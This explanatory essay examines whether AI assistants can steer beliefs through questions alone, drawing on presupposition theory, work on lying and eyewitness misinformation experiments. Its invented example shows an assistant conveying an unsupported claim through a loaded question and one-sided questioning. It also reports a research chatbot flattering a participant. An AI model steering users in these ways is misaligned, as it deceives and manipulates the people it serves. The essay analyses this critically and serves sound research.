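# Can an AI steer beliefs through questions alone, without asserting anything?

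## Questions, assertions and what counts as steering

A conversational AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude can influence what people believe by asking questions as well as by telling them things. Companies and researchers now build assistants that tutor, interview and coach people largely through questions, and a question makes no claim that a fact-checker could look up. Steering beliefs means moving them in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intends it. Finding out whether questions alone can do this requires both experiments and a decision about what counts as a question.

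In an invented example, Marta tells an assistant that she will vote against closing her town's high street to cars because the shops will lose customers. The assistant asks what makes her think most customers drive there, and she admits she is guessing. It asks whether traffic has ever put her off going, and she says it has, twice in December. When it asks, "Wouldn't the street be more pleasant without cars?", she says it probably would. It asks why trade went up in the towns that have already done this, and Marta supposes that people linger when they can walk about. Finally, the assistant asks how she feels about the vote now, and she says she will probably support the closure.

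Marta now believes something about trade in other towns, although the assistant has stated nothing and there may be no such towns. Her only evidence is that the assistant asked her to explain it.

### Asking and asserting

Philosophers disagree about what assertion is, but one family of theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* fits Marta's case well because it ties assertion to responsibility. Charles Sanders Peirce and William Alston emphasise blame, since a speaker who asserts something false gives the audience a right to complain. Robert Brandom emphasises the conversation that follows, in which the speaker owes a reply to fair challenges ("How do you know that?") and hearers may build on the claim and refer doubters back to the speaker. An assertion, then, puts a claim forward as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. If the assistant had told Marta that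 trade went up elsewhere, she could have asked for its source. Because it didn't, she has nobody to refer a sceptical neighbour to if she repeats the point.

Asking is a different act from asserting. On the standard account, which goes back to John Searle and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* sets out, to ask is to request information, if the question is a real one, or a display of knowledge, if it is an exam question. The assistant's questions to Marta don't quite fit either description, because it has no use for the information and is not grading her. It asks them for the effect that answering has on her.

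The logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel define a direct answer as one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question". A question's presupposition is whatever has to be true for any direct answer to be true. The question of why trade went up has a true direct answer only if trade did go up. Marta could have replied that it didn't, or that she had never heard of this, but most theorists would call those replies corrective rather than direct. She gave a direct answer, which also presupposes that trade went up.

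Leading and loaded questions are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A leading question suggests which answer the asker expects, as "Wouldn't the street be pleasanter without cars?" does. A loaded question has a disputed presupposition that every direct answer accepts. Marta can resist the leading question by saying no. But if she is asked to explain the rise in trade, any explanation she offers accepts that trade rose, so she has to reject the question itself. Whether a question is loaded also depends on the situation. The same words would be harmless if she and the assistant had both just read reliable figures showing the rise.

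Socratic questioning is a series of questions that asks a person to state, examine and test the reasons for a belief. Rossi's essay *The Maieutic Machine*, which argues for AI systems that ask more and answer less, distinguishes two sides of it: the elenchus, which exposes tensions in what someone claims, and maieutics, from the Greek for midwifery, which helps people bring out ideas of their own. She concedes that Socrates' questions had a direction and that an AI's would too, since somebody or something chooses which assumption to challenge and when to stop. She adds that users may find this influence especially hard to recognise, because questions look less directive than statements. In Marta's conversation, asking what made her think that customers drive was a good Socratic question, but the set of questions was unfair because the assistant tested her reason for opposing the closure and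 never tested any reason for supporting it.

A sentence phrased as a question can still make an assertion. "Is not Switzerland a peace-loving nation?" is a rhetorical question with the force of an assertion, and "Did you know that trade went up?" is a way of telling somebody that it did. The philosopher Andreas Stokke holds that questions can mislead but cannot be lies. However, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues report in *Can a Question Be a Lie?* that ordinary speakers do call a question a lie when it carries a presupposition that the asker believes false and means to convey, so ordinary speakers may count more questions as assertions. Treating every presupposition as a hidden assertion seems too strong, because almost nothing would then count as a question. Even "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that there was a meeting. It is more workable to count rhetorical questions as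 assertions and to count questions with presuppositions, including loaded ones, as questions.

### The strict case and the loose case

In the strict case, a questions-only dialogue, the AI asks questions and never states, confirms, corrects or summarises anything. In the loose case, it also says "correct", sums up what the person has told it, or offers guidance. Even saying "correct" asserts that the person's last answer was true, and a summary asserts that the person holds certain views while leaving others out.

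Most systems described as Socratic belong to the loose case, as their makers' instructions show. A good example is Chip, a chatbot that Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built to talk with people who believed a conspiracy theory, described in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*. Chip practises street epistemology, a style of conversation that explores how someone came to a belief without debating it. *Instructions to “street epistemologist” chatbot* requires one question at a time and forbids evaluation or praise, which is nearly the strict case. But it also tells Chip to guide the person gently towards possible contradictions, to offer different possible meanings of the belief, and to close with a summary "highlighting key points and areas where I showed willingness to reconsider".

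Chip did not always stay neutral either. In one conversation in Meyer and colleagues' *Examples of written reflections on conspiracy theory belief uncertainty*, a participant believed that somebody had murdered the financier Jeffrey Epstein to protect a criminal network. When asked about contrary evidence, the participant said they would have to accept undeniable proof. Chip replied that this "highlights your adaptability to information", a compliment that describes the participant as open to changing their mind. The closing summary mentioned this willingness again, and the participant approved the summary.

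A more recent system lets the AI make even more statements. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) from Google DeepMind and MIT gave participants seven minutes with an "AI Reflector" before they discussed a public policy in groups of three. The researchers told the model to stay neutral, not to persuade, and to ask a question only where the answer would deepen the person's thinking. It could also point out assumptions and introduce one competing consideration directly, and in the last two minutes it was to turn towards a summary of the person's view. These choices are sensible for a study of how to improve discussion, but they mean that a participant who reconsidered might have been responding to a consideration the AI supplied.

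An experiment can show that questions changed people's beliefs only if questions distinguish the people who changed from those who did not. With Chip, any change could also have come from the remarks between the questions or the summary at the end. The conditions in these two studies that come closest to questions alone have no chatbot. Meyer and colleagues asked some participants to reflect on their reasons for the belief, and others to reflect on their reservations. Li and colleagues had one group write answers to three fixed prompts, which asked for their view and the main consideration behind it, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. These participants received no remarks after they wrote, but they also received no follow-up questions based on their answers, which an AI can ask and a printed form cannot. Neither study includes an AI that adapts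 its questions to each answer and never says anything else, which is the condition that would settle the matter.

Labels can also mislead in the other direction. *Just the Facts* (2026) studies persuasive dialogues in which a chatbot argues people out of conspiracy theories, changing one feature at a time. In its "No Facts" condition, the AI is told to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning, but it still says that the theory is false. The condition therefore differs from Chip, although both could look like persuasion without information. It is close to the reverse of a questions-only dialogue because the AI asserts a claim without supporting it, so any effect it has is evidence about contradicting people without giving reasons.

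### Four routes from a question to a belief

A question can presuppose a claim, so anyone who answers it directly accepts the claim too. Marta was busy explaining why trade had risen and didn't question whether it had.

A question can suggest the expected answer through a word like "wouldn't" or through the choice of options. Going along is easier than objecting, and a person who has agreed out loud may start to reason from what they agreed to.

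An AI's questions can determine which of a person's own reasons come to mind. Marta already knew about the December traffic, but nobody asked her about the afternoons when she drove in to collect something heavy.

A question can also reveal what the asker seems to think, since people tend to wonder why they were asked it. If Marta thinks the assistant is well informed and notices that it questions only the case against closure, she may treat its apparent opinion as evidence.

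An assistant can partly address three of these by dropping disputed presuppositions, balancing the options it offers and varying which side it challenges. Selection is harder to remove because every question directs attention to something and away from something else. It also doesn't depend on trust in the asker, since even a question on a printed card can direct attention. Selection is therefore the route most likely to remain in an assistant whose individual questions all look neutral.

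### Changed answers, changed memories, changed beliefs

Marta's answer had changed by her last reply, but she may have said what the conversation made natural to say, and she may still vote against the closure. If she were asked in different words an hour later, she might give her old answer again.

A question can also change a person's memory without changing her opinion. Suppose the assistant had asked how long she sat behind the delivery van that December, and a month later she described a van that was never there. Her opinion of the closure could be unchanged. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses have mostly measured changes in memory, and survey researchers have mostly measured changes in opinion, so a finding from either field does not automatically apply to political or moral beliefs.

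The third outcome is a changed belief that lasts. To establish it, a researcher would want to see the new view hold up some weeks later, under a different wording and with a different asker, and preferably in something the person does. Short studies cannot meet this standard. Li and colleagues recorded participants' stances at the start, after the reflection stage and after the group discussion, all within a session that averaged thirty minutes. Meyer and colleagues compared ratings on a 0-to-10 scale before and after each task, and when they warn that reflection could also weaken true beliefs, they add "at least in the short term". The way belief is measured can also create an apparent change. *Just the Facts* raises the possibility that part of the effect in the original conspiracy dialogues came from asking people to rate an AI's restatement of their theory, which they might endorse less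 firmly than their own version for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

None of the three outcomes is steering by itself, because steering has a direction. If conversations move half of users towards a policy and half away from it, beliefs change but the average may not. Li and colleagues therefore report how far people moved separately from which way they moved. They don't treat a change of mind as good or bad in itself, because it could come from real reflection or from the AI's influence. However, an assistant that drew everyone towards the middle would be steering all of them without moving the average, because the shifts of supporters and opponents would cancel out.

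### Where AI systems ask questions now

Tutoring is the most familiar setting. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a version of ChatGPT that combines Socratic questioning with hints, quizzes and personalised feedback, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer stey by step* notes that Anthropic had introduced a similar Learning Mode for Claude that April. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) applies the approach to misinformation, with a chatbot that teaches people to spot bad arguments by asking them questions. Tutors of this kind belong to the loose case, and they should, because a mathematics tutor that never confirmed an answer would frustrate students. Mixing assertions with questions also matters less in tutoring, since student and tutor usually agree that there is a right answer and that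 the student wants to reach it.

Research interviewers come closer to the strict case. In December 2025 Anthropic had a version of Claude interview 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears for AI, using a set list of questions and follow-ups that depended on the replies. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, many people began by talking about productivity, then named other priorities when asked what achieving this would make possible for them. A wish to automate e-mail, for example, became a wish for more time with family. Anthropic interprets these later answers as what people had really wanted, which may be right. But someone asked for the hope behind a wish will look for something more important than e-mail, and the interviews cannot show whether the question revealed a person's priority or led them to pick one.

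In Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation*, three researchers respond to the study by considering what is lost when such tools do the interviewing. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compares chat interviews led by AI with those led by humans. The instructions in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) put whatever the respondent brings up ahead of the questionnaire and call follow-up questions a very important task. Good interviewers work this way too, but it means that no two respondents receive the same questions, so nobody can check the wording in advance as they could with a printed survey.

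There is less evidence on coaching, though demand for it is clear, and 13.7 percent of Anthropic's respondents mainly wanted personal growth or better wellbeing, with AI as a guide, coach or support. A coach asks about a person's own aims and relationships, so the person often has no outside fact to check a slanted question against.

Deliberation tools deal with contested political topics, where steering would matter a good deal. Li and colleagues tried the AI Reflector on subjects such as work requirements for Medicaid and live facial recognition by police. *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (2026) describes StanceLab, which gives the user several AI personas that look for vague claims, missing context and likely objections before the user decides whether to join a discussion. Li and colleagues would like to see reflection prompts on sites such as Reddit and X, and suggest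 that thirty seconds of prompting before someone posts a comment might be enough to make a difference.

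## How a question can convey a claim

Marta came to believe that trade had gone up in other towns, though nobody told her so. Philosophers and linguists studied how this happens long before chatbots existed, mostly under the heading of presupposition. Their work also bears on when a listener is right to believe such a claim and whether the asker can honestly deny having made it.

### What survives a "no"

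The usual test for a presupposition is to alter the sentence, for instance by negating it or making it a question, and check which claims still follow. "Marta has stopped driving into town" conveys that she used to drive in and that she no longer does. "Marta hasn't stopped driving into town" still conveys that she used to, but not that she no longer does. The same is true of "Has Marta stopped driving into town?" Her past driving is the presupposition, and someone who answers "yes" or "no" accepts it either way.

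The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) recommends altering a sentence in several ways to test for a presupposition, because a single alteration can mislead. Both "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't, so it is doubtful that the tasting is an ordinary presupposition. Stephen Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* describes another test, based on whether a listener could sensibly interrupt to question what was assumed. If somebody mentions that they don't have to pick up their guru after all, the listener can reply, "hold on a minute, you have a guru?"

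Linguists call words and constructions that regularly introduce presuppositions "triggers". The encyclopedia lists ten kinds, which it describes as a small sample. The assistant could easily have used any of these five with Marta.

| Trigger | Question | What a direct answer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| the | Did the shopkeepers' protest affect your view? | Shopkeepers protested |
| why | Why did trade go up in those towns? | Trade went up |
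| stop | Have you stopped driving into town? | She used to drive in |
| realise | When did you realise the shops would cope? | The shops would cope |
| again | Would you drive there in December again? | She has done so before |

A small change of wording often removes a presupposition. Changing "Do you realise the shops would cope?" to "Do you think the shops would cope?" removes the presupposition that they would. But the same word can carry a presupposition in one sentence and not in another. "Know" usually presupposes that what follows is true, but an American general who said in 2008, "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive", wasn't taking it for granted that the Taliban leader was alive. Software therefore needs more than a list of words to find presuppositions in transcripts.

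### Common ground and accommodation

Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, treats presupposing as something speakers do, and asks what they must believe about each other to do it. A claim is common ground in a conversation if everyone accepts it for the purposes of that conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. People can have the same information without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Betty e-mails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know she is coming, but this becomes common ground between them only if she writes to them jointly.

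On this account, a speaker presupposes whatever they believe to be common ground. A speaker can also make a claim common ground by behaving as though it already were. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport, and Bob didn't know she had a sister. He can tell from her words that she is treating the sister's existence as shared information, and he assumes she would know whether she has a sister. So he believes her, and the information becomes shared without either of them putting it up for discussion.

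Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called this process accommodation. His rule is that if somebody says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within certain limits and provided that nobody objects. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, which require four. In conversation, a speaker who presupposes something that nobody has agreed to usually gets away with it, because the score changes to make the move correct. Lewis did not assume that everyone is cooperating, and he mentions debaters who each try to get the other to presuppose parts of their case.

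Accommodation works best when the new information is unremarkable and fits easily with what the listener already knows, which limits the claims a question can convey. *What is Presupposition Accommodation?* (von Fintel, 2000) gives the example of a daughter who tells her father she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. The father has never heard of a fiancé, and news that important should be announced directly. If the assistant had asked Marta why the mayor took money from the cycling lobby, she would probably have stopped to ask what it was talking about. A rise in trade in some unnamed towns was dull enough to pass unchallenged, even though her vote depended on it.

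### Why answering is easier than objecting

A listener could insist that the speaker state the claim openly and defend it, but von Fintel gives two reasons why listeners often don't. They may have no view of their own, assume that the speaker knows, and trust the speaker not to say anything inappropriate or false. Or the claim may matter so little to them that they would rather keep the conversation running smoothly.

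Listeners who accept a presupposition because they trust the speaker come to believe it, while those who accept it to keep the conversation smooth may not. In one of Stalnaker's cases, Alice refers to "the man drinking a martini", and Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier. Bob may not correct her, since they are talking about who the man is. He then accepts something he believes to be false for the purposes of the conversation, which is why Stalnaker defines common ground by acceptance and not by belief. So a transcript in which someone answers a loaded question does not show that they believe its presupposition, because they may have let it pass out of politeness.

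Objecting also takes more work than answering. Marta could answer the question about trade just by thinking of a reason it might rise. To object, she would have had to notice the background claim while thinking of that reason, decide that she had no grounds for believing it, and change the subject from her own view to the assistant's assumption.

An objection can also offend, because it means telling the asker that they have got something wrong or taken a liberty. People often hold back complaints that are much more justified. MIT News reports on work by the philosopher Sam Berstler about groups whose members are courteous in their official dealings and resentful in their unofficial ones. In her example, Linda is angry that Brad has divulged company secrets but does not confront him, because an open accusation might start a bigger conflict than she will tolerate. A chatbot can't bear a grudge,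 so its users may find it easier to object than Linda does. But noticing the implied claim still takes effort, and a user who is enjoying the conversation has a reason to answer and move on.

### The answers a question allows

Questions can also convey claims through the answers they leave out. The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed in 1958 that to know what a question means is to know what would count as an answer to it. On his view, the possible answers form a set that covers every possibility, and no two of them can both be true. "Did trade go up?" has two possible answers, and "Which month had the most trade?" has twelve, ignoring ties.

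The question "Was it A or B?" offers A and B as its possible answers. Because the answers are supposed to cover every possibility, leaving out C presupposes that C is false. Suppose Marta is wondering why a bakery closed, and she assigns a 30% probability to the rent, 30% to the traffic and 40% to the owner retiring. The assistant asks, "Did it close because of the rent or because of the traffic?" If she accepts the presupposition, her probability for retirement drops to zero and the other two rise to 50% each. She now thinks traffic is 20 percentage points more likely to be the cause, although she has learned nothing about it. Adding "or for some other reason" to the question would have prevented this.

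In speech, intonation can help show which question is meant. If the bakery question ends on a rising tone, the speaker may be asking whether either of the two was the cause, and "no" is a good answer. With a falling tone on "traffic", the speaker is asking her to choose one. A typed question has no tone, so the reader has to guess which one the assistant meant.

Hamblin's sets only partly explain leading questions. "Would the street be pleasanter without cars?" and "Wouldn't the street be pleasanter without cars?" have the same two possible answers, but only the second suggests which one the asker expects. The linguists Maribel Romero and Chung-hye Han argued in 2004 that a negation at the front of a yes-or-no question always conveys that the speaker believed, or at least expected, the positive answer. "Doesn't John drink?" suggests that the speaker thought he did, whereas "Does John not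 drink?" can be a neutral question, for example from someone serving wine.

"Don't you think the street would be pleasanter?" applies more pressure, because it asks for Marta's opinion while hinting at the asker's own. If she says no, she is also disagreeing with the asker.

With a rhetorical question, the asker treats only one answer as possible. The literal answer to "Who wants to breathe exhaust fumes?" could be anyone, but the speaker means that nobody does. One way to tell a rhetorical question from a biased one is to check whether the asker could accept an unexpected answer without backing down. If Marta answers the biased question by saying that the street would not be more pleasant, the assistant can take that as information and ask why. If she answers the rhetorical question by saying that plenty of people don't mind a few fumes, she has contradicted the asker. A rhetorical question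 therefore breaks the rules of a questions-only dialogue, while a biased one does not.

### How much should a listener believe?

The wording of a question can be evidence, so someone who picks up a belief from a question is not necessarily gullible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is.

Suppose there has been a robbery, and a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the robbers came by car. Somebody who has looked into the case asks, "Did you see the car?" Assume that this informed asker is four times as likely to mention "the car" if there was one as if there wasn't. The listener's new probability should be:

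(0.10 × 4) / (0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.4 / 1.3 ≈ 0.31

The listener started with odds of one to nine in favour of a car, or 10%. The question multiplies the odds by four, which makes them four to nine, or about 31%. Accommodation can therefore be reasonable, since a listener who stayed at 10% would be ignoring evidence. Von Fintel's trusting listener updates in this way, relying on what the speaker seems to know, as people do when they accept testimony.

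But a listener who answers directly accepts far more than a 31% chance that there was a car. If the next question is "What colour was it?" and the listener says, "Dark, I think," both of them are now talking as if there had certainly been one. To bring the listener's belief to 50%, the asker would have to be nine times as likely to mention a car when there was one as when there wasn't. To bring it to 90%, the asker would have to be 81 times as likely. Under Stalnaker's distinction, the listener can consistently accept the car for the sake of the conversation while still thinking that there probably wasn't one. Finding out whether people keep the two apart afterwards takes experiments, and psychologists have put questions much like this one to eyewitnesses.

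The result also depends on who is asking. Somebody who knows nothing about the robbery is just as likely to mention a car whether or not there was one, so the listener should stay at 10%. Often the listener can't tell whether the asker is informed. Suppose the asker is equally likely to be informed or to be reading from a prepared list. The informed asker mentions the car 80% of the time if there was one and 20% of the time if there wasn't, and the list includes a car half the time either way. The listener would then expect to hear about a car 65% of the time if there was one and 35% if there wasn't. The question is only about 1.9 times as likely if there was a car, so the listener should move from 10% to about 17%.

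Repetition should add little evidence, because an asker who has mentioned the car once will probably keep mentioning it regardless of what happened. If the listener suspects that the asker wants to plant the idea of a car, the question might deserve no weight.

Marta doesn't know whether the assistant's question is based on knowledge. The assistant has learned from an enormous amount of text, which could make it better informed about town centres than anyone she knows. It could also have asked only because people often ask such questions, without drawing on facts about any particular town. These two possibilities justify very different amounts of belief, but she can't tell them apart from the wording.

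### Can a question be a lie?

If a question can give someone a reason to believe something, it seems odd to say that the asker claimed nothing. Philosophers have mostly approached this through the difference between lying and misleading. In an example Jennifer Saul discusses in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), a dying woman asks her doctor how her son is. The doctor saw the son the day before and found him healthy, but has since learned that he died in an accident. It would be a lie to answer "Your son is fine." The answer "I saw your son yesterday and he was fine" is true, but most philosophers call it misleading.

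Andreas Stokke would class deceptive questions with the doctor's true but misleading reply. He defines lying as saying something you believe is false and proposing to make it common ground. He holds that a presupposition is not part of what a speaker says, and that nobody can assert something by presupposing it. Suppose Anna knows there is no maths exam tomorrow and texts a classmate who has been off sick, "Have you revised for the maths exam tomorrow?" On Stokke's account, she misleads him without lying.

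Viebahn and colleagues put Anna's case and seven similar ones to 471 native English speakers. Among those who answered yes or no, between 72% and 97% said the asker had lied, depending on the case and on which other questions they had to answer. Letting some participants also say that the asker had misled or deceived the other person made little difference to how many said the asker had lied.

Ordinary speakers distinguish lying from other deception, and they count these questions as lying. The researchers gave another 214 participants a mixture of cases to test whether people simply call every deception a lie. Among those asked only whether there was a lie, an average of 93% said there was for the questions, compared with 50% for misleading statements like the doctor's and 44% for deceptive behaviour, such as packing bags and leaving in a taxi so that an annoying neighbour will think one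 has gone away.

The choice of questions probably helped, because the four in this comparison were the ones that participants in the earlier experiment had most readily called lies. Three of them begin "Did you know that", "Have you heard that" and "Did you notice how", which are familiar ways of telling people things. In the fourth, a man with no children asks for a pound for his ill son. Anna's text message looks much more like a real question, and so does Mike asking Alex whether he is going to a party that Mike knows is not happening. When 180 further participants rated either the questions or the matching statements on a seven-point scale, the gap was widest for these two cases. Anna's exam question scored 6.05 and the matching statement 6.87, while the party question scored 5.75 and its statement 6.82. These scores are the better guide to an AI's loaded questions, which would mostly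 resemble Anna's, and they are still well above the midpoint of four.

Viebahn and colleagues answer the possible objection that a theory of lying need not follow ordinary usage. They point out that Stokke himself appeals to what "any competent judge" would say, and that moral debates about lying concern lying as people normally understand it. Stokke also tentatively concedes that someone could lie by asking, "Was Ames, as the press reported, a successful spy?" when the press had reported nothing of the kind. This concession counts against the legal scholar Stuart Green's broader view that questions cannot be lies because they are neither true nor false.

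In *Lying with Presuppositions*, Viebahn challenges the assumption that all lies are assertions. On his account, liars commit themselves to something they believe is false, and a speaker can do that by presupposing it. This fits the experiments well, because it counts Anna as a liar and the doctor as merely misleading. It would also explain how an assistant could assert nothing and still be committed to a claim. However, the account needs limits. For example, Viebahn and his colleagues doubt that a speaker who offers a mere conjecture is always lying when the conjecture presupposes something the speaker believes is false.

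In all these experimental cases, the speaker knew the claim was false and wanted the other person to believe it. An AI might ask why trade went up without believing anything about trade or intending anything by the question. Its question might then not be a lie even by ordinary standards, but Marta would be just as misinformed. The label may also matter less than it appears to, because some philosophers, including Saul, dispute the common view that the doctor does something worse by lying than by misleading.

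### "I was only asking"

People who have conveyed something without saying it can try to deny it later. In *Just saying, just kidding*, Camp discusses mobsters and others who say something innocuous while sending another message "off record". She finds that insinuation gives speakers considerable but incomplete protection, both in ordinary conversation and in law. Others can still hold a speaker to account if every reasonable interpretation of the words commits the speaker to the hidden message.

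By that standard, the assistant could not easily disown its question about trade. Almost any reasonable reading of "Why did trade go up in the towns that have already done this?" assumes that trade went up. "Have you looked at what happened to trade in other towns?" is much easier to disown, because the asker could be hinting that the news is good or just making a sensible suggestion without knowing the answer. A presupposition can be found in a question's wording, but an asker who steers by choosing what to ask about can nearly always give an innocent explanation for each question.

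How plausible an innocent explanation must be is a matter of judgement. When Senator James Risch questioned the former FBI director James Comey in 2017, he stressed that President Trump had only said he hoped Comey would let the investigation of Michael Flynn go, and had not ordered him to. *Sounds of Silence, or Are We Responsible for What We Avoid Saying* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2017) objects that if even the remotest reinterpretation were enough to excuse a speaker, insinuation would become a literal "get out of jail free" card. A fair standard has to depend on what a reasonable listener would have understood.

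In *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability*, Monaco notes that people also insinuate things to be polite, and objects to the assumption that they must intend to use the deniability this gives them. An assistant that a company trained to be tactful might likewise hint at conclusions that neither it nor the company planned to deny.

If an acquaintance had asked Marta the same question and she had replied, "Wait, did trade go up?", the acquaintance would have had to respond, and could have stood by the claim, withdrawn it or admitted to guessing. An assistant that only asks questions can do none of these, because each would be an assertion. It can only ask her what she thinks. Although the rule stops the assistant from stating a falsehood, it also stops it from correcting one that its question has conveyed.

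## Misleading questions and false memories

Witnesses can answer a question about a nonexistent getaway car while doubting that there was one, but some later say they saw it. This is an example of the misinformation effect, in which misleading information encountered after an event distorts people's memory of it. The information can come from a news report or another witness, but the founding experiments used misleading questions, as did a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot asked them.

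### "Smashed" and "hit"

Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist then at the University of Washington, ran the best-known of the early experiments with a student, John Palmer. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they made contact. The question used a different verb for each group of nine students, either "smashed", "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted". Estimates averaged 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The students were poor judges of speed. On average, they estimated 37.7 miles per hour for a crash staged at 20 and 36.1 for one of the crashes staged at 40, so changing the verb affected their estimates more than doubling the real speed did.

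Loftus and Palmer considered two explanations. The verb might have swayed a student who was unsure whether to say 30 or 40, without changing the student's memory of the crash. Or it might have changed the memory, in which case the student should also recall other signs of a violent crash. To find out, they showed 150 new students a film of a four-second pile-up. Fifty answered the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question, and 50 no question about speed. A week later they all answered ten new questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed.

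The speed question doesn't mention glass, so a search of the questions for false claims would not have found one about it. The students seem to have concluded from "smashed" that the crash was severe and added the glass themselves. Higher speed estimates account for only part of the difference. Among students who estimated the speed at 6 to 10 miles per hour, 27% of the "smashed" group and 9% of the "hit" group reported glass. The "hit" group did about as well as the students who weren't asked about speed, so estimating the speed did little harm in itself.

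### The barn that wasn't there

Loftus next studied presuppositions. In an experiment with Guido Zanni, 100 students watched a film of a car accident and then answered 22 questions. Half of them read questions such as "Did you see the broken headlight?", and the other half read the same questions with "a" in place of "the". Students who read "the" were more likely to report seeing the object, whether or not it had been in the film. But the experiment recorded only the answers to the altered questions, so it doesn't show whether the wording changed the students' memories or only their answers.

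Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, avoided this problem by varying an early question and giving everyone the same later one. After watching a film of an accident, 75 students estimated the speed of a white sports car "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road". Another 75 answered the same question with no mention of a barn. The film showed no barn, but a week later 13 students in the first group (17.3%) said they had seen one, compared with 2 in the second (2.7%). Most students who were asked the barn question did not report a barn, but the question still produced several false reports.

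A false number in a question can shift people's memories toward it. Forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class, then answered a question that mentioned either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, the first group remembered an average of 6.40 demonstrators and the second group 8.85. Only a tenth of each group gave the number from the question, and without those students the averages were still 6.67 and 8.50, so most of the difference didn't come from students repeating a number they had read.

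Presuppositions can also make reports more accurate. In another of Loftus's experiments, a car actually ran a stop sign. When an early question mentioned the sign, 53% of students later said they had seen it, compared with 35% when the question mentioned only the car's right turn. An accurate report therefore does not show that the questions left the witness's memory unchanged.

The most useful experiment for judging an AI's questions compares questions that presuppose something with questions that only ask about it. Loftus showed 150 students a film, shot from inside a car, that ends with the car hitting a baby carriage. One group then answered direct questions about things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another group answered questions that presupposed the same things, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Both groups also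 answered 40 filler questions that disguised the purpose, and a control group answered only the filler questions. The table gives the percentage of each group who said a week later that they had seen each thing.

| False detail | Control | Direct question | False presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| Truck at the start | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Centre line on the road | 8 | 14 | 26 |
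| Woman pushing the carriage | 26 | 36 | 54 |
| Barn | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Average | 8.4 | 15.6 | 29.2 |

False presuppositions produced significantly more errors than direct questions did. Direct questions produced more errors than the control condition on all five details, and although the difference was not significant, they may not be harmless. The number of errors also depended heavily on what people would have guessed anyway. For example, a man was pushing the carriage, but a quarter of the control group remembered a woman, and the false presupposition that it was a woman roughly doubled that figure.

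Loftus proposes that people picture the scene to answer the question, and that the picture then becomes part of their memory. But the same pattern would appear if the students' memories hadn't changed and they had treated the question's wording as evidence, because "the children getting on the school bus" is better evidence of a bus than "Did you see a school bus?"

### What happens to the original memory

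Loftus and Palmer suggested that what people see and what they learn afterwards merge into a single memory, and that people then can't tell which details came from where. Psychologists have since developed this into two explanations. One is overwriting, in which the false detail permanently replaces the true one. The other is source confusion, in which both details survive but people mistake where the false one came from. For example, Marta might picture a delivery van clearly and forget that she first pictured it while answering the assistant.

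In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the standard experiments gave no good evidence of damage to the original memory, because misled people could score lower without losing any memory. Suppose a film shows a hammer, a later text calls it a screwdriver, and the test asks people to choose between the two. In a control group of 100 people who don't read the misleading text, 40 remember the hammer and the other 60 guess. Half of those guesses are right, which makes 70 correct answers. In a misled group of 100, 40 people also remember the hammer, but 30 of the others choose the screwdriver because they recall it from the text. The remaining 30 guess and 15 of them are right, so the score falls to 55.

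McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test. They offered the hammer and a wrench, which had appeared in neither the film nor the text. If the text had wiped out memories of the hammer, misled viewers should have done worse than the control group. The two groups did about equally well. This counts against overwriting as the main explanation, but it leaves open whether people sincerely believed they had seen a screwdriver, because that wasn't an option in the new test. It also provides little evidence about the barn, since there was no original object for the barn to replace.

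People may also know the truth but give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, tested this possibility with a video of a car accident made in the game Grand Theft Auto. Participants who read statements from other supposed witnesses that named the wrong traffic sign chose the right sign less often. The researchers then repeated the experiment with four signs to choose from and had participants bet points according to how confident they were. The effect shrank but did not disappear, and they conclude that a wish to comply explains only some of the errors.

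In a third experiment, Wiechert and colleagues reversed the order, so that participants encountered the misleading version before the real one. Misinformation can't overwrite or block a memory that does not exist yet. But if people choose the wrong sign only because it is more active in their minds, they might still choose it when it comes first. The misinformation effect vanished, which favours the overwriting and blocking explanations, although the researchers warn that the changed order might itself have caused the result. Their false details came in statements, so the experiments explain the misinformation effect in general better than the effect of questions.

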